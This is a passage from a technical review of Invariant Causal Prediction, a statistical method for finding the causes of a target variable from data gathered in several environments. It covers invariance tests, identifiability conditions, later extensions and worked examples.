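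For each accepted set, Peters and colleagues use a rectangular confidence region. They fit the regression to the pooled data from all environments and give each coefficient an interval of its estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error. The multiple comes from the t-distribution, with α divided by the number of coefficients in the set. Pooling is valid for S* because S* is invariant, and it gives shorter intervals than a single environment would.

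The union of the intervals can be much wider than any one of them. In the data on American school pupils, the test accepted 1,565 of the 8,192 sets, and the final interval for each variable covered the intervals from all the accepted sets. At the 90% level, the final interval excluded zero for only two variables, the pupil's test score and whether the father had a college degree.

### Method I: predicting one environment from the others

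The general procedure does not specify how to test a set for invariance. The 2016 paper gives two tests for linear models. Both check whether the regression coefficients and the residual variance are the same in every environment. This hypothesis is weaker than invariance, which requires the whole distribution of the noise to be the same. Every invariant set satisfies the weaker hypothesis, so a valid test of it is also valid for ICP. Some sets that are not invariant may satisfy it too, and accepting them can make ICP miss causes, but not select false ones.

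Method I uses a test that the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960. For a set S and an environment e, it fits a regression of Y on S to the observations from all the other environments and uses it to predict Y in environment e. Let D be the vector of prediction errors. The test statistic is

F = DᵀΣ_D⁻¹D / (σ̂² n_e), where Σ_D = I + X_e(X₋ₑᵀX₋ₑ)⁻¹X_eᵀ

Here n_e is the number of observations in environment e, and X_e holds their values for the predictors in S, plus a column of ones for the intercept. X₋ₑ is the same matrix for the n₋ₑ observations from the other environments, and σ̂² is the residual variance of the regression fitted to them. In Σ_D, the identity matrix I accounts for noise in the observations from e. The other term accounts for uncertainty in the fitted coefficients, which affects predictions most where the predictor values are far from those used in the fit.

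If the noise is normal and the coefficients and noise variance are the same in all environments, this statistic follows an F-distribution with n_e and n₋ₑ − |S| − 1 degrees of freedom, where |S| is the number of predictors in S. Its values are then usually close to 1, and larger values mean that the regression predicts environment e worse than expected under these assumptions. Method I repeats the test with each environment as e and rejects S if any p-value is below α divided by the number of environments. This Bonferroni correction is necessary because each test can reject S* by chance.

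In the worked example, the regression for the empty set is just the average of Y. With equally many observations in both environments, predicting environment 2 from environment 1 gives a statistic of about 5/2 = 2.5 in large samples, which is a reason to reject the empty set. Predicting environment 1 from environment 2 gives about 0.4, which is not a reason to reject because the errors are smaller than expected.

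Method I is exact for normal noise, even in small samples, provided that no predictor in the regression is a linear combination of the others. Peters and colleagues note that the method relies on normal noise, although rank tests could replace Method I where that assumption is doubtful, and that it is hard to extend to nonlinear models or categorical targets. They add that it can be slow, because it has to invert a matrix Σ_D for every set, and Σ_D has as many rows and columns as there are observations in environment e. They suggest using a random subsample of a few hundred observations.

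We can compute the numerator DᵀΣ_D⁻¹D without inverting Σ_D. The numerator equals the increase in the sum of squared residuals when we add the observations from environment e to the regression, so two ordinary regressions are enough.

### Method II: comparing residuals from one regression

Method II fits a single regression of Y on S to the data from all environments and then compares the residuals between environments:

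1. For each environment, a t-test compares the mean of its residuals with the mean of the residuals from all other environments. A Bonferroni correction combines the results across environments.
2. An F-test compares the variances in the same way, again with a Bonferroni correction.
3. The p-value for the set is twice the smaller of the two combined p-values. Method II rejects the set if this is below α.

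This is faster but only approximate, because the tests treat the fitted coefficients as if they were known exactly. The F-test for variances also depends on normal noise, and with heavy-tailed noise it can reject equal variances far too often. Method II does extend easily to other kinds of regression. For the school data, where the target is whether a pupil obtained a bachelor's degree, Peters and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which predicts a probability, and compared the residuals between their two groups of pupils.

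Fitting one regression to all the data can also hide a difference in slopes. Suppose Y = X + noise in one environment and Y = −X + noise in another of the same size, with the same distribution of X, centred on zero. The pooled slope is zero, so the residuals equal Y, which has the same mean and variance in both environments. Method II therefore accepts {X}, although the slope has changed sign. Method I rejects it, because a slope fitted in one environment predicts Y badly in the other. Wrongly accepting {X} doesn't invalidate the coverage guarantee, but it can leave an unsuitable set among those the procedure intersects.

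In the worked example, both methods can detect the non-invariant sets, but they need different amounts of data. The table shows the values that the two statistics approach in large samples, again with the same number of observations in each environment.

| Set | Method I: statistic for predicting environment 2 | Method II: residual variance in environment 2 divided by that in environment 1 |
|---|---|---|
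| None | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| X₁ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| X₂ | 1.33 | 1.21 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 1.00 | 1.00 |

ICP can miss a cause because one wrong set is hard to reject, even when the evidence against the empty set is very strong. With 100 observations per environment and α = 0.05, Method I rejects a set when its statistic exceeds about 1.48, and Method II when the variance ratio exceeds about 1.65. Both nearly always reject the empty set but usually accept {X₂}. The accepted sets are then {X₁}, {X₂} and {X₁, X₂}, which have no variable in common, so ICP identifies no causes. With 1,000 observations per environment, the thresholds fall to about 1.13 and 1.17. Method I then rejects {X₂} almost always, and Method II rejects it in roughly 70% of samples.

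Speed can matter more than this in large problems. In the yeast data, Method I took roughly ten times as long as Method II, even with subsamples of 1,000 observations. Peters and colleagues mainly used Method II there, partly because subsampling could discard the few informative observations.

The software reflects the same trade-off. The Python package causalicp implements only Method II. *Invariant Causal Prediction* (Meinshausen, 2019), the manual for the R package by the method's developers, recommends an exact test for small samples. By default, the R package tests for shifts in the mean and variance of the residuals. Users can add a check for correlation between predictors and residuals within each environment, which would catch the reversed slope above. They can also choose a rank test or a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions, or supply their own test.

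Either method can stop early when there is no cause to report. Peters and colleagues suggest testing the empty set first, then single variables, then larger sets. Once the test accepts the empty set, or the accepted sets have no variable in common, later results can't change the report. However, computing the coefficient region still requires testing the remaining sets, since S* may be among them. Meinshausen warns in his manual that stopping at an accepted empty set leaves intervals that no longer have the stated coverage for values other than zero. ICP has to test all the sets to report a cause, unless the analyst can limit the number of causes in advance or use a faster search.

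### Information that the intersection leaves out

The accepted sets can be informative even when the report is empty. In the example with 100 observations per environment, the accepted sets are {X₁}, {X₂} and {X₁, X₂}. No variable appears in all three, but each set contains at least one of X₁ and X₂. If S* is among them, at least one of these two predictors must be a cause. This conclusion has the same 95% guarantee as the original report. Heinze-Deml and colleagues proposed reporting the smallest groups of variables that must contain at least one cause.

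Li and Goeman extend the idea to any group R of variables. Their lower bound on the number of true causes in R is the smallest number of variables that R shares with any accepted set. With probability at least 1 − α, the bounds for all groups are correct at once, so an analyst can choose the groups after looking at the data. The proof is the same as before, because all the bounds hold whenever the test accepts S*.

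The gain can be large when predictors are hard to tell apart. Li and Goeman simulated data with ten predictors, eight of them causes, and 11 environments of 50 observations each. With α = 0.05 and weak interventions, ICP selected 1.37 variables on average, while the lower bound on the number of causes among all ten predictors averaged 3.24. In the school data, ICP selects two variables, while the bound shows with 90% confidence that at least five of a certain group of eight are causes.

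They conclude that the bounds should replace the original report, which can be recovered from them as the largest group whose members are all certain to be causes. The bounds require no extra assumptions, so there is little reason not to compute them. They are less useful to someone who needs to know which variable to act on, because knowing that five of eight variables are causes does not identify any particular one as a cause.

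Li and Goeman also offer a looser guarantee, which limits the expected share of false causes among those reported instead of the probability of reporting any false cause. In the school data, using this guarantee added one variable, an indicator for pupils who were neither African American nor Hispanic. They thought it was more plausible as a proxy for school quality or family background than as a cause.

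### When the test rejects every set

Sometimes no set is invariant. For example, suppose environment 2 of the worked example doubles the variance of ε, the target's own noise. The variance of Y rises from 2 to 3, the residual variance given X₁ rises from 1 to 2, and the regressions on X₂ and on both predictors also change. With enough data, the test rejects all four sets.

If Assumption 1 holds, the test rejects every set with probability at most α, because it would have to reject S*. Rejecting every set is therefore evidence that the assumption has failed. The reason could be a change in the target's equation, a hidden confounder or a nonlinear relationship.

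The second step of the procedure then has no sets to intersect. Niels Richard Hansen, a statistician at the University of Copenhagen, pointed out in the discussion that by the usual mathematical convention, the intersection of no sets is the set of all predictors. A variable is left out of an intersection only if some set lacks it, and here there are no sets. Under that convention, ICP would report both X₁ and X₂ as causes. Peters and colleagues instead define the intersection as empty in this case, so ICP reports nothing.

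Hansen observed that the usual convention has a technical advantage, because adding environments then never reduces the set of identifiable causes. Under the authors' convention, adding an environment that disturbs the target can reduce the set from {X₁} to nothing. Li and Goeman adopt the usual convention, partly because it has a simpler link to their p-values. To recover the authors' convention, they have to modify the p-values so that no variable counts as significant when the test rejects every set.

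The coverage guarantee holds under both conventions, because rejecting every set includes rejecting S*. The difference matters when Assumption 1 is false and the guarantee no longer applies. With enough data, the procedure may then select every predictor as a cause under the usual convention, while under the other it selects none. The second convention is safer in practice.

ICP gives the same empty result when the environments or the sample provide too little information and when no set of variables fits the data. Meinshausen's R package distinguishes the two cases by marking the whole model as rejected if no set reaches a minimum p-value. By default, this cutoff is α or 0.01, whichever is larger.

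A higher cutoff gives more protection against a wrong model but also discards some correct ones. For the yeast data, Peters and colleagues required a p-value above 0.1 for at least one set, and Method II then predicted eight effects that they could check, of which six were correct. With a cutoff of 0.01, the method predicted 21 such effects, of which nine were correct. Method I did not show the same decline (three of four were correct at the higher cutoff and six of seven at the lower one), but these numbers are too small to establish a difference between the methods.

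## Which causes can be found, and from what data

The coverage guarantee concerns validity, the absence of false causes, and holds for any choice of environments. A method that never reported any causes would satisfy it. Power, the ability to find the true causes, depends on both the environments and the sample size. The environments determine which causes are identifiable, and more observations can't make up for environments that differ in the wrong places. The sample size determines how many of the non-invariant sets the tests reject.

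With one environment, no cause is identifiable, because the empty set is trivially invariant. Adding environments can only rule out sets, so as long as some set remains invariant, the set of identifiable causes stays the same or grows. Peters and colleagues write this as S(𝓔₁) ⊆ S(𝓔₂) whenever 𝓔₁ ⊆ 𝓔₂, where S(𝓔) is the set of identifiable causes under the environments 𝓔.

### Intervening on every predictor

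Their Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the identifiable causes are all the parents of Y. It assumes a linear structural equation model with normal noise, no hidden confounders and one environment without interventions. Any one of the following is then enough:

- For each predictor, there is an environment that holds this predictor alone at a value other than its usual mean.
- For each predictor, there is an environment that changes the noise of this predictor alone. The change may be a factor whose mean square is not 1, or a shift that has a nonzero mean or a positive variance.
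- There is only one further environment, but in it the noise of every predictor changes at once, each by its own random factor or shift.

To see why the first condition works, let β be the true coefficients, with βₖ = 0 for every predictor that is not a parent, and let γ be some other candidate. The residual under γ is

Y − Xγ = Σₖ (βₖ − γₖ)Xₖ + ε

At least one predictor with a wrong coefficient, Xⱼ, has no directed path to any of the others with wrong coefficients. In the environment that fixes only Xⱼ, at the value aⱼ, the other terms in the sum and ε keep their distribution, because none of them is a descendant of Xⱼ. The mean of the residual therefore shifts by (βⱼ − γⱼ)(aⱼ − E[Xⱼ]), which is not zero. Since this happens in some environment for every γ other than β, every invariant set must contain all the predictors with nonzero entries in β, which are the parents of Y. The argument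 also rules out nonzero coefficients on the effects of Y, because their correct coefficients are zero.

Noise interventions change the variance of the residual, either instead of its mean or along with it. The third condition is more surprising because a single untargeted disturbance can replace many separate experiments. Suppose the disturbance multiplies each noise term by a random factor. Under a wrong γ, the residual is normal in the first environment but not in the second, where it contains the noise of Xⱼ times a varying factor. That product is not normal, and a sum of independent terms is normal only if each term is.

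That argument uses the whole distribution of the residual, while Methods I and II compare only coefficients and variances. Peters and colleagues give an example where this difference matters. In it, Y = X + ε and the noise of X is multiplied by a random factor with mean square 1, such as one that is 0.5 half of the time and about 1.32 otherwise. The variance of Y is the same in both environments, so the empty set passes a test of means and variances, although the shape of the distribution has changed.

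### Why the mean is a bad value to choose

The first condition excludes the predictor's usual mean, and the earlier example of cancelling effects shows why. Its equations are

X₂ = ε₂  
X₃ = −X₂ + ε₃  
Y = X₂ + X₃ + ε

Let each noise term have mean 0 and variance 1. The empty set was invariant when an experimenter held X₂ at zero in one environment and X₃ at zero in another. The value chosen for X₂ makes no difference, because its two effects on Y cancel. But if the experimenter holds X₃ at b, then Y = ε₂ + b + ε, which has mean b, so the distribution of Y stays the same only if b = 0, the mean of X₃.

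For b = 1, the mean of Y rises to 1 in the last environment, so the empty set fails. The set {X₂} fails because its slope is 0 without intervention and 1 when X₃ is fixed. The set {X₃} also fails, because its slope goes from 1/2 to 1 when X₂ is fixed. Only {X₂, X₃} is left, so ICP can find both causes. The failure at b = 0 occurs only if the coefficients cancel exactly, the noise variances are equal, and the intervention sets the variable to exactly its mean. An experimenter who can choose the intervention value can avoid the last condition by setting the variable well away from its mean.

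### One well-placed intervention

Intervening separately on every predictor is sufficient but often unnecessary. Under the conditions of Theorem 3 in the 2016 paper, a single intervention reveals all the parents. The intervention must act on a youngest parent, one with no directed path to any other parent, and every other parent must have an arrow into that youngest parent. The theorem also assumes that the coefficients and noise variances come from a continuous distribution, so exact cancellation has probability zero. The analyst does not need to know which variable the intervention acted on.

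Take two parents, X₁ and X₂, with X₁ also acting on X₂:

X₁ = ε₁  
X₂ = X₁ + ε₂  
Y = X₁ + X₂ + ε

All noise variances start at 1. The table compares the effect of raising the variance of ε₂ to 4 in the second environment with the effect of raising the variance of ε₁ to 4 there instead.

| Set | Noise of X₂ changes | Noise of X₁ changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Variance of Y: 6 → 9 | Variance of Y: 6 → 18 |
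| X₁ | Residual variance: 2 → 5 | Slope 2, residual variance 2 in both |
| X₂ | Slope: 1.5 → 1.2 | Slope: 1.5 → 1.8 |
| X₁ and X₂ | Invariant | Invariant |

Disturbing X₂, the parent of Y that is itself caused by X₁, leaves only the full set {X₁, X₂} invariant, so ICP finds both causes even though X₁ was not disturbed. Disturbing X₁ leaves {X₁} invariant as well, so ICP finds only X₁, even though this disturbance has a larger effect on Y. When X₂ is disturbed, an invariant set has to contain X₂ to block the path from the disturbance through X₂ to Y. But X₂ is a common effect of the disturbance and X₁, so conditioning on it opens a path through X₁, which the set can block only by containing X₁ too. Without the arrow from X₁ to X₂, there would be no such path, and ICP would find only X₂.

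Mogensen, Thams and Peters (2022), in *Invariant Ancestry Search*, turned this kind of reasoning into a formula. They assume faithfulness, no hidden variables, and an environment E that nothing in the system influences and that does not act on Y directly. The identifiable causes are then

PA(Y) ∩ (CH(E) ∪ PA(AN(Y) ∩ CH(E)))

where PA, CH and AN stand for parents, children and ancestors. In words, a parent of Y is identifiable if the environment acts on it directly, or if it has a child that is an ancestor of Y and on which the environment acts directly. Interventions on effects of Y identify no causes. They only help to rule those effects out.

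Under this formula, measuring one more variable can make ICP lose its only finding. Suppose that rain affects the river only through soil moisture, that both are in the data, and that the environments differ only in rainfall. Soil moisture is then the river's only parent, but it is not identifiable, because the environment does not act on it directly and it does not affect rain. The sets {rain} and {soil moisture} are both invariant and share no variables, so their intersection is empty. If soil moisture had not been measured, rain would have counted as the parent and ICP could have reported it. Adding an environment with different drainage, which acts on soil moisture directly, would make soil moisture identifiable.

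### What the family of invariant sets looks like

Gamella and Heinze-Deml (2020), in *Active Invariant Causal Prediction*, derived several rules for reading the whole collection of invariant sets instead of only its intersection. They work with "intervention stable" sets, which block every path in the graph from an intervention to Y. Every stable set is invariant. The converse can fail through a numerical coincidence, even under faithfulness, and they conjecture that such coincidences have probability zero. Their rules are as follows:

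- A parent of Y that the experimenter intervened on directly belongs to every stable set.
- If the experimenter intervened directly on a child of Y, no stable set contains that child or anything downstream of it.
- The empty set is stable exactly when no intervention acted on an ancestor of Y.
- Every ancestor of Y belongs to at least half of the stable sets.

The last rule holds because adding an ancestor of Y to a stable set always gives another stable set, so each stable set without the ancestor pairs with one that includes it. A variable in fewer than half of the stable sets is therefore not a cause of Y, direct or indirect. Appearing in half of them does not show that a variable is a cause, since a variable unrelated to Y can do so too.

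Patel describes the family more completely, under stronger conditions. The paper represents the distribution of Y given a set of predictors as an operator between reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces, which are function spaces with a convenient notion of distance. A set is invariant if its operator is the same in every environment. The sum of the operators' squared distances from their average measures how far the set is from invariance. If the environments' predictor values overlap and the kernel is rich enough to distinguish distributions, this condition is equivalent to Y ⊥ E | X_S, so it identifies nothing that ICP could not. However, it does not assume a particular form for the relationship between Y and the predictors.

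Patel's result that the invariant sets are exactly those with all the parents and no descendants of Y depends on the two conditions mentioned earlier, usually grouped together as diversity. "Parent activation", the failure of invariance for every set that lacks a parent, occurs if some environment shifts each parent relative to the other parents and the shift does not cancel out on its way to Y. "Descendant activation", the same failure for every set that contains a descendant, occurs if, for each descendant, some environment disturbs a mechanism on a path from Y to it.

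Invariant sets can include descendants. In the original river example, where only the rainfall is altered, {rain, gauge} is invariant although the gauge is an effect of the river. Nothing disturbed the gauge, so descendant activation fails and the theorem does not apply. The theorem excludes descendants mostly by assuming that the environments exclude them. Patel acknowledges that the conditions specify what the environments must reveal without deriving it from the graph.

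Parent activation alone makes the parents the unique smallest invariant set, although Patel presents this as a consequence of both conditions. The parents are invariant, and under parent activation every other invariant set contains them, whether or not it also contains an undisturbed effect. ICP's intersection of the invariant sets therefore also equals the parents under this condition alone. An analyst who wants to find the parents has to worry much more about whether the environments disturb the causes than about whether they disturb the effects.

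Parent activation can fail even when the experimenter intervenes on every parent. If the effect of the parents on Y levels off, a large shift in one parent can push Y onto the flat part of the curve, where shifts in the other parents no longer affect it. Patel simulated environments in which parent activation held, held weakly, and failed. The average overlap between the reported set and the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.41 to 0.15 and then to 0.03. The reported sets shrank towards the empty set rather than gaining wrong variables.

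### Do too few interventions cause false findings?

In 2016, researchers disputed whether ICP behaves this well. In the published discussion, Qingyuan Zhao, Charles Zheng, Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani of Stanford University argued that ICP produces false causal findings when there are "not enough interventions", because the parents are then not identifiable and other invariant sets exist. Peters and colleagues replied that the coverage guarantee does not require strong interventions or any particular type of intervention, and attributed the Stanford group's result to an unrepresentative run.

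The theory supports the reply. Weak or scarce interventions do leave non-causal sets invariant, but accepting these extra sets can only remove variables from ICP's report. According to the Stanford list itself, a small sample leads to an empty report because the test accepts too many sets. Weak interventions also make the test accept too many sets, so they should also lead to an empty report.

ICP's guarantee limits how often it reports a false cause, but the share of its reports that are false can still rise. This can happen as interventions weaken, because true findings become rarer while occasional false ones remain.

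Strong interventions may be the greater danger to validity, because they can invalidate the test. When environments occupy different ranges of the predictors, a flexible test can reject the true parents because of that separation, even though the target's behaviour has not changed. In one of Patel's linear simulations, two natural nonparametric tests at a nominal level of 5% rejected the parents in 49% and 100% of runs. The test that Patel adopted rejected them in between 6% and 9%. The coverage guarantee assumes a valid test, so it does not apply to the first two.

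### Reporting ancestors

When several small sets are invariant, their intersection omits most of the variables in them. Invariant ancestry search, proposed by Mogensen and colleagues, instead returns the union of the minimally invariant sets, which are those that stop being invariant if any member is removed. In the example with soil moisture, the minimally invariant sets are {rain} and {soil moisture}, so ancestry search returns both variables, while ICP returns none.

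With unlimited data and under the assumptions of the formula, the union contains only ancestors of Y, includes every variable ICP would report, and is itself invariant. However, it does not distinguish direct causes from indirect ones, which may not matter to someone who wants to know which variables could influence Y at all. The union still contains only ancestors when some variables are hidden, but there may then be no invariant set of observed variables.

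With finite data, the guarantee is weaker than ICP's. The reported variables are all ancestors with probability at least 1 − α only in the limit of large samples, and only if the test can detect the sets that are not invariant. ICP's guarantee does not depend on the test's power, because wrongly accepting a set can only remove variables from an intersection, whereas it can add variables to a union. In the earlier example with 100 observations per environment, the tests usually accept {X₂}, although X₂ is an effect of Y. ICP then reports nothing, but the union of the minimal accepted sets is {X₁, X₂}, so X₂ is wrongly reported as an ancestor.

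Mogensen and colleagues guard against this by testing the empty set at a much stricter significance level, such as one in a million. The method then reports nothing unless the environment clearly affects Y. When the effect is that clear, the tests are also more likely to reject the other wrong sets. For systems with many variables, the method tests only sets up to a chosen size, which keeps the guarantee about ancestors but may miss some of them.

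Their results on the yeast data depend heavily on that guard. Using only single genes and the empty set, with the empty set tested at a level of 10⁻¹², ancestry search found 23 pairs of a gene and a supposed ancestor, seven of them correct. ICP found eight pairs, six of them correct by the same criterion. Lowering the level to 10⁻¹⁵ or less raised the share of correct pairs from ancestry search above 80%, but left five pairs or fewer.

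### Bounding the number of false causes

Li and Goeman draw more information from the accepted sets without weakening the guarantee. They give a lower bound on the number of true causes in a group of variables, and subtracting it from the size of the group gives an upper bound on the number of false ones. In the soil moisture example, at least one of the two variables is a direct cause, so at most one is not. Unlike the guarantee for ancestry search, their guarantee holds in finite samples and does not require the tests to have power.

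In one data set from a simulation where eight of the ten predictors were causes, ICP with α = 0.1 reported three variables, all of them true causes. The lower bound on the number of causes was six.

Their looser guarantee, on the expected share of false causes, needs different machinery. The usual corrections are no help, because comparing each variable's p-value with α already rules out any false report with probability 1 − α, and there is no correction left to relax. They turn to e-values, which are non-negative statistics whose average is at most 1 when the hypothesis is true, so that large values count as evidence against it. For every group G of predictors, they convert the p-value for the hypothesis "no variable in G is a cause" into an e-value e_G. A set R is then an admissible report if, for every G,

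e_G ≥ |R ∩ G| / (α|R|)

Let G be the set of predictors that are not causes. The share of false causes in R, |R ∩ G| / |R|, is at most αe_G, and the average of αe_G is at most α. The bound αe_G holds for all admissible sets at once, so the analyst may choose among them after seeing the list.

In the simulated data set above, the list had 16 sets, and the largest added two true causes to the three that ICP found. In another, with α = 0.2, ICP reported one variable, while the list included a set of seven. Two of those seven were not true causes. This share can exceed 20% in a single sample because the guarantee limits only the average share over samples. With weak interventions and a small α, the method sometimes found fewer true causes than ICP.

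### Choosing the next experiment

Reinterpreting the same tests can't make up for the lack of an informative environment. In the 2016 discussion, Linbo Wang, Shizhe Chen and Ali Shojaie pointed out that intervening on every predictor is too expensive when there are many. They suggested first using observational data to find a smaller set likely to contain the parents.

Gamella and Heinze-Deml build a sequential procedure around this problem. Each round intervenes on one variable, adds the new environment to the data, runs ICP again and uses the accepted sets to choose the next variable. A set that is not invariant across the old environments cannot become so when a new one arrives, so each round retests only the sets that passed before. The aim is to hit the parents, because a parent that receives a direct intervention belongs to every stable set. Three strategies narrow the choice:

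- The Markov strategy considers only the Markov blanket of Y, which consists of its parents, its children and the children's other parents. With finite data, the lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero, estimates the blanket.
- The empty-set strategy compares Y with and without the latest intervention. If its distribution has not changed, the variable is not an ancestor of Y, and the procedure never chooses it again.
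- The ratio strategy skips, for the current round, any variable that appears in fewer than half of the accepted sets.

The procedure still reports the intersection of the accepted sets. If the researcher fixes the number of rounds T in advance and runs each at level α/T, the final intersection contains only true causes with probability at least 1 − α. A poor choice of experiment wastes effort but does not weaken this guarantee.

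In simulations with 300 random linear models of 12 variables, the empty-set strategy did well with 10, 100 and 1,000 observations per intervention. The Markov strategy made fast progress at first, but if the lasso missed a parent, the procedure never intervened on it and kept repeating experiments that gave no new information. Choosing interventions at random was slower at first than most of the strategies, but it was the most robust when the number of experiments was unlimited, because no estimation error could permanently exclude a parent.

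Gamella and Heinze-Deml also compared their procedure with ABCD, a Bayesian method for choosing experiments. Both methods used 1,000 observations without intervention and ten from each experiment. ABCD's early estimates were closer to the true set of parents but included false causes, and further experiments removed only some of them. The ICP procedure often identified no parents in the first rounds. Over 50 rounds it came close to recovering all of them, and its rate of false findings stayed under control throughout.

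## Nonlinear models, time series and many variables

The coverage guarantee holds for any valid test of invariance. An analyst can therefore replace the linear tests when the target responds nonlinearly to its causes, when it is a count or a category, or when the boundaries between environments are unknown. Having many predictors is a different problem, because each additional predictor doubles the number of sets to test.

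### What a wrong linear model does

Suppose that Y = X² + ε, where X is normal with variance 1 and has mean 0 in one environment and mean 1 in another. The straight line that best predicts Y from X has slope 0 and intercept 1 in the first environment, but slope 2 and intercept 0 in the second. The equation for Y is the same in both, but X covers a different part of the curve in each, so a linear test with enough data rejects the true set {X}.

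Often the linear test then rejects all the other sets too, and ICP reports nothing. But the guarantee depends on accepting S*, and Heinze-Deml and colleagues give two examples in which rejecting it leads to a wrong report. In one of them, the environments shift X₁, and

X₂ = √(3X₁ + η₂)  
X₃ = √(2X₁ + η₃)  
Y = X₂² − X₃² + ε

The parents of Y are X₂ and X₃, but Y is not a linear function of them. Substituting the first two equations into the third gives Y = X₁ + η₂ − η₃ + ε, which is linear in X₁. The linear test therefore accepts {X₁} and rejects {X₂, X₃}, so ICP returns X₁ as a direct cause of Y when it is an indirect cause.

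The other example is worse. The environments again shift X₁, and

Y = X₁ + ½X₁² + ε  
X₂ = ½X₁² − X₁ + Y + δ

where ε and δ are normal with the same variance. It follows that X₂ = X₁² + ε + δ, and so Y = X₁ + ½X₂ + ½(ε − δ). Since ε − δ is independent of ε + δ, this is a correct linear regression of Y on X₁ and X₂, with the same coefficients and noise in every environment. No other set passes the linear test, so ICP reports X₂, an effect of Y, as a cause. The coefficients have to be finely tuned for this to happen exactly.

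### Tests for nonlinear relationships

Without linearity, the hypothesis for a set S is Y ⊥ E | X_S. Peters and colleagues suggested fitting a nonlinear regression in each environment and testing whether the fitted functions agree. Heinze-Deml and colleagues compared six other tests:

| Test | What it checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel conditional independence | Whether a general measure of dependence between Y and E, given X_S, is zero | Controls the error rate only in large samples, and not equally fast for all distributions |
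| Residual prediction | Whether E and X_S can predict the residuals of a flexible regression | Needs additive noise of a known shape |
| Invariant environment prediction | Whether Y improves the prediction of E from X_S | Needs near-optimal prediction models |
| Invariant target prediction | Whether E improves the prediction of Y from X_S | Misses changes in the noise variance |
| Invariant residual distribution | Whether the residuals from one pooled regression have the same distribution in every environment | Needs noise with a constant spread, and can miss slopes that reverse |
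| Invariant conditional quantiles | Whether Y exceeds its predicted quantiles equally often in every environment | Can miss changes in the noise that balance out across predictor values |

The fifth is similar to Method II but nonlinear. It fits a flexible regression, such as a random forest or a generalised additive model (a sum of one smooth curve per predictor), to all the data. It then compares the residuals from each environment with those from the rest, using either their whole distribution or their location and spread.

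In more than 27,000 simulations based on one six-variable graph, all six tests kept the rate of false reports at or below about 5%, as intended. The residual-distribution test with additive curves matched or nearly matched the best test for every target. However, power was low. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap between the reported and true sets reached about a third for a target with one parent and about a tenth for a target with three.

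For one target, raising the sample size from 2,000 to 5,000 reduced the power, because small biases in the flexible regression became statistically significant and the test rejected the true set S* too often. False reports stayed rare, since wrongly rejecting S* does not always produce one.

A linear test has more power when the relationship is linear. Heinze-Deml and colleagues therefore recommend it to anyone with strong reasons to believe in linearity. Others might start with linear ICP and turn to a nonlinear version if the linear test rejects every set, correcting the significance level for the two attempts.

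### Defining sets

Low power and correlated predictors often leave accepted sets with no variable in common. In the fertility data, nonlinear ICP with the quantile test at α = 0.1 accepted three sets:

- under-five mortality
- infant mortality, imports and urban population
- infant mortality, education spending, exports and income per head

The accepted sets have no variable in common, so Heinze-Deml and colleagues use defining sets, which are minimal groups of variables that must contain at least one cause. A defining set shares at least one variable with every accepted set and loses this property if we remove any of its members.

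Here every defining set must include under-five mortality, the only member of the first accepted set. It must also include either infant mortality, which belongs to the other two accepted sets, or one of the two remaining variables from the second set and one of the three remaining from the third. This gives seven defining sets. The smallest consists of the two mortality rates, which are so highly correlated that either can often replace the other. With 90% confidence, at least one of them causes fertility, but we can't tell which from the data.

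The pair also helps predict the effect of a policy. When Heinze-Deml and colleagues varied only one of the two rates in the accepted models, the predicted effect on fertility was not consistently different from zero, because some accepted models leave that rate out. When they raised both together, every accepted model predicted higher fertility.

### Why no nonlinear test is valid in general

The simulations can show only that the tests behaved well in the cases tried. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that no useful test can have a guaranteed error rate across all continuous distributions. If a test rejects with probability at most α under every continuous distribution that satisfies conditional independence, then it also rejects with probability at most α under every continuous distribution that violates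 it, so it is no better than rejecting at random. The theorem holds at every sample size and also covers the comparison of a target's conditional distributions in two environments.

Suppose the river responds to rain differently in two regions, so invariance fails. Now imagine a second world in which digits far beyond the decimal point in the rainfall record encode the region. The exact rainfall then determines the region, so the region adds no information once we know the rainfall, and invariance holds. A test that has to be valid for every possible code cannot tell the two worlds apart, although someone who knew the code could.

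The theorem applies only when the variable we condition on is continuous. If rainfall took only a few values, we could compare the regions separately at each value. The theorem also doesn't apply to linear ICP, because a linear equation with normal noise rules out such codes. Any other test needs some other restriction, and the coverage guarantee depends on it.

Shah and Peters propose a test, the generalised covariance measure, whose restriction is easier to judge. For ICP with two environments, it regresses Y and the environment separately on X_S, then tests whether the two sets of residuals are correlated. The regressions can use any method. The test has the right error rate in large samples if the product of their mean squared prediction errors shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the sample size. It detects only correlation, so it misses an environment that changes only the variance of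 the noise.

### Counts, categories and survival times

Subtracting a prediction from the target makes little sense if the target is a category, or a survival time that is known only to exceed the length of the study. Lucas Kook and colleagues (2025) extended ICP to such targets through transformation models, one of several extensions reviewed by Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026), in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data*. In its simplest form, a transformation model is

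P(Y ≤ y | X_S = x) = F(h(y) − xβ)

where F is a fixed distribution function and h is an increasing function that the analyst estimates from the data. Logistic regression for ordered categories and the proportional hazards model for survival times both have this form. A set is invariant if the same h and β work in every environment.

Kook and colleagues replace ordinary residuals with score residuals, which measure how the likelihood of an observation would change if the model's prediction moved slightly. In logistic regression, the score residual is the outcome, coded as 1 or 0, minus the predicted probability of a 1. Their main test checks whether the score residuals correlate with the environment, much as the generalised covariance measure does. The test controls its error rate in large samples, provided the transformation model is correct.

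### Ordered data with unknown change points

In sequential data, such as monthly records, conditions may change at unrecorded times. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data* warns that estimating the change points first and then using the segments as environments can invalidate the coverage guarantee if the search for change points uses the predictors, and that a search using only the target may miss changes in the predictors.

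The method in that paper does without environments. A set S is invariant if a single linear equation with independent normal noise of constant variance holds at every time point. The test has these steps:

1. Regress Y on S using all the observations, and divide the vector of residuals by its length.
2. Compute a statistic that measures how much these scaled residuals change over time.
3. Replace Y with simulated normal noise and repeat the first two steps many times.
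4. Reject S if the observed statistic is larger than all but a share α of the simulated ones.

The simulation works because the scaled residuals do not depend on the unknown coefficients or noise variance. If P is the matrix that projects onto the predictors in S, and S is invariant, then

(I − P)Y / ‖(I − P)Y‖ = (I − P)ε / ‖(I − P)ε‖

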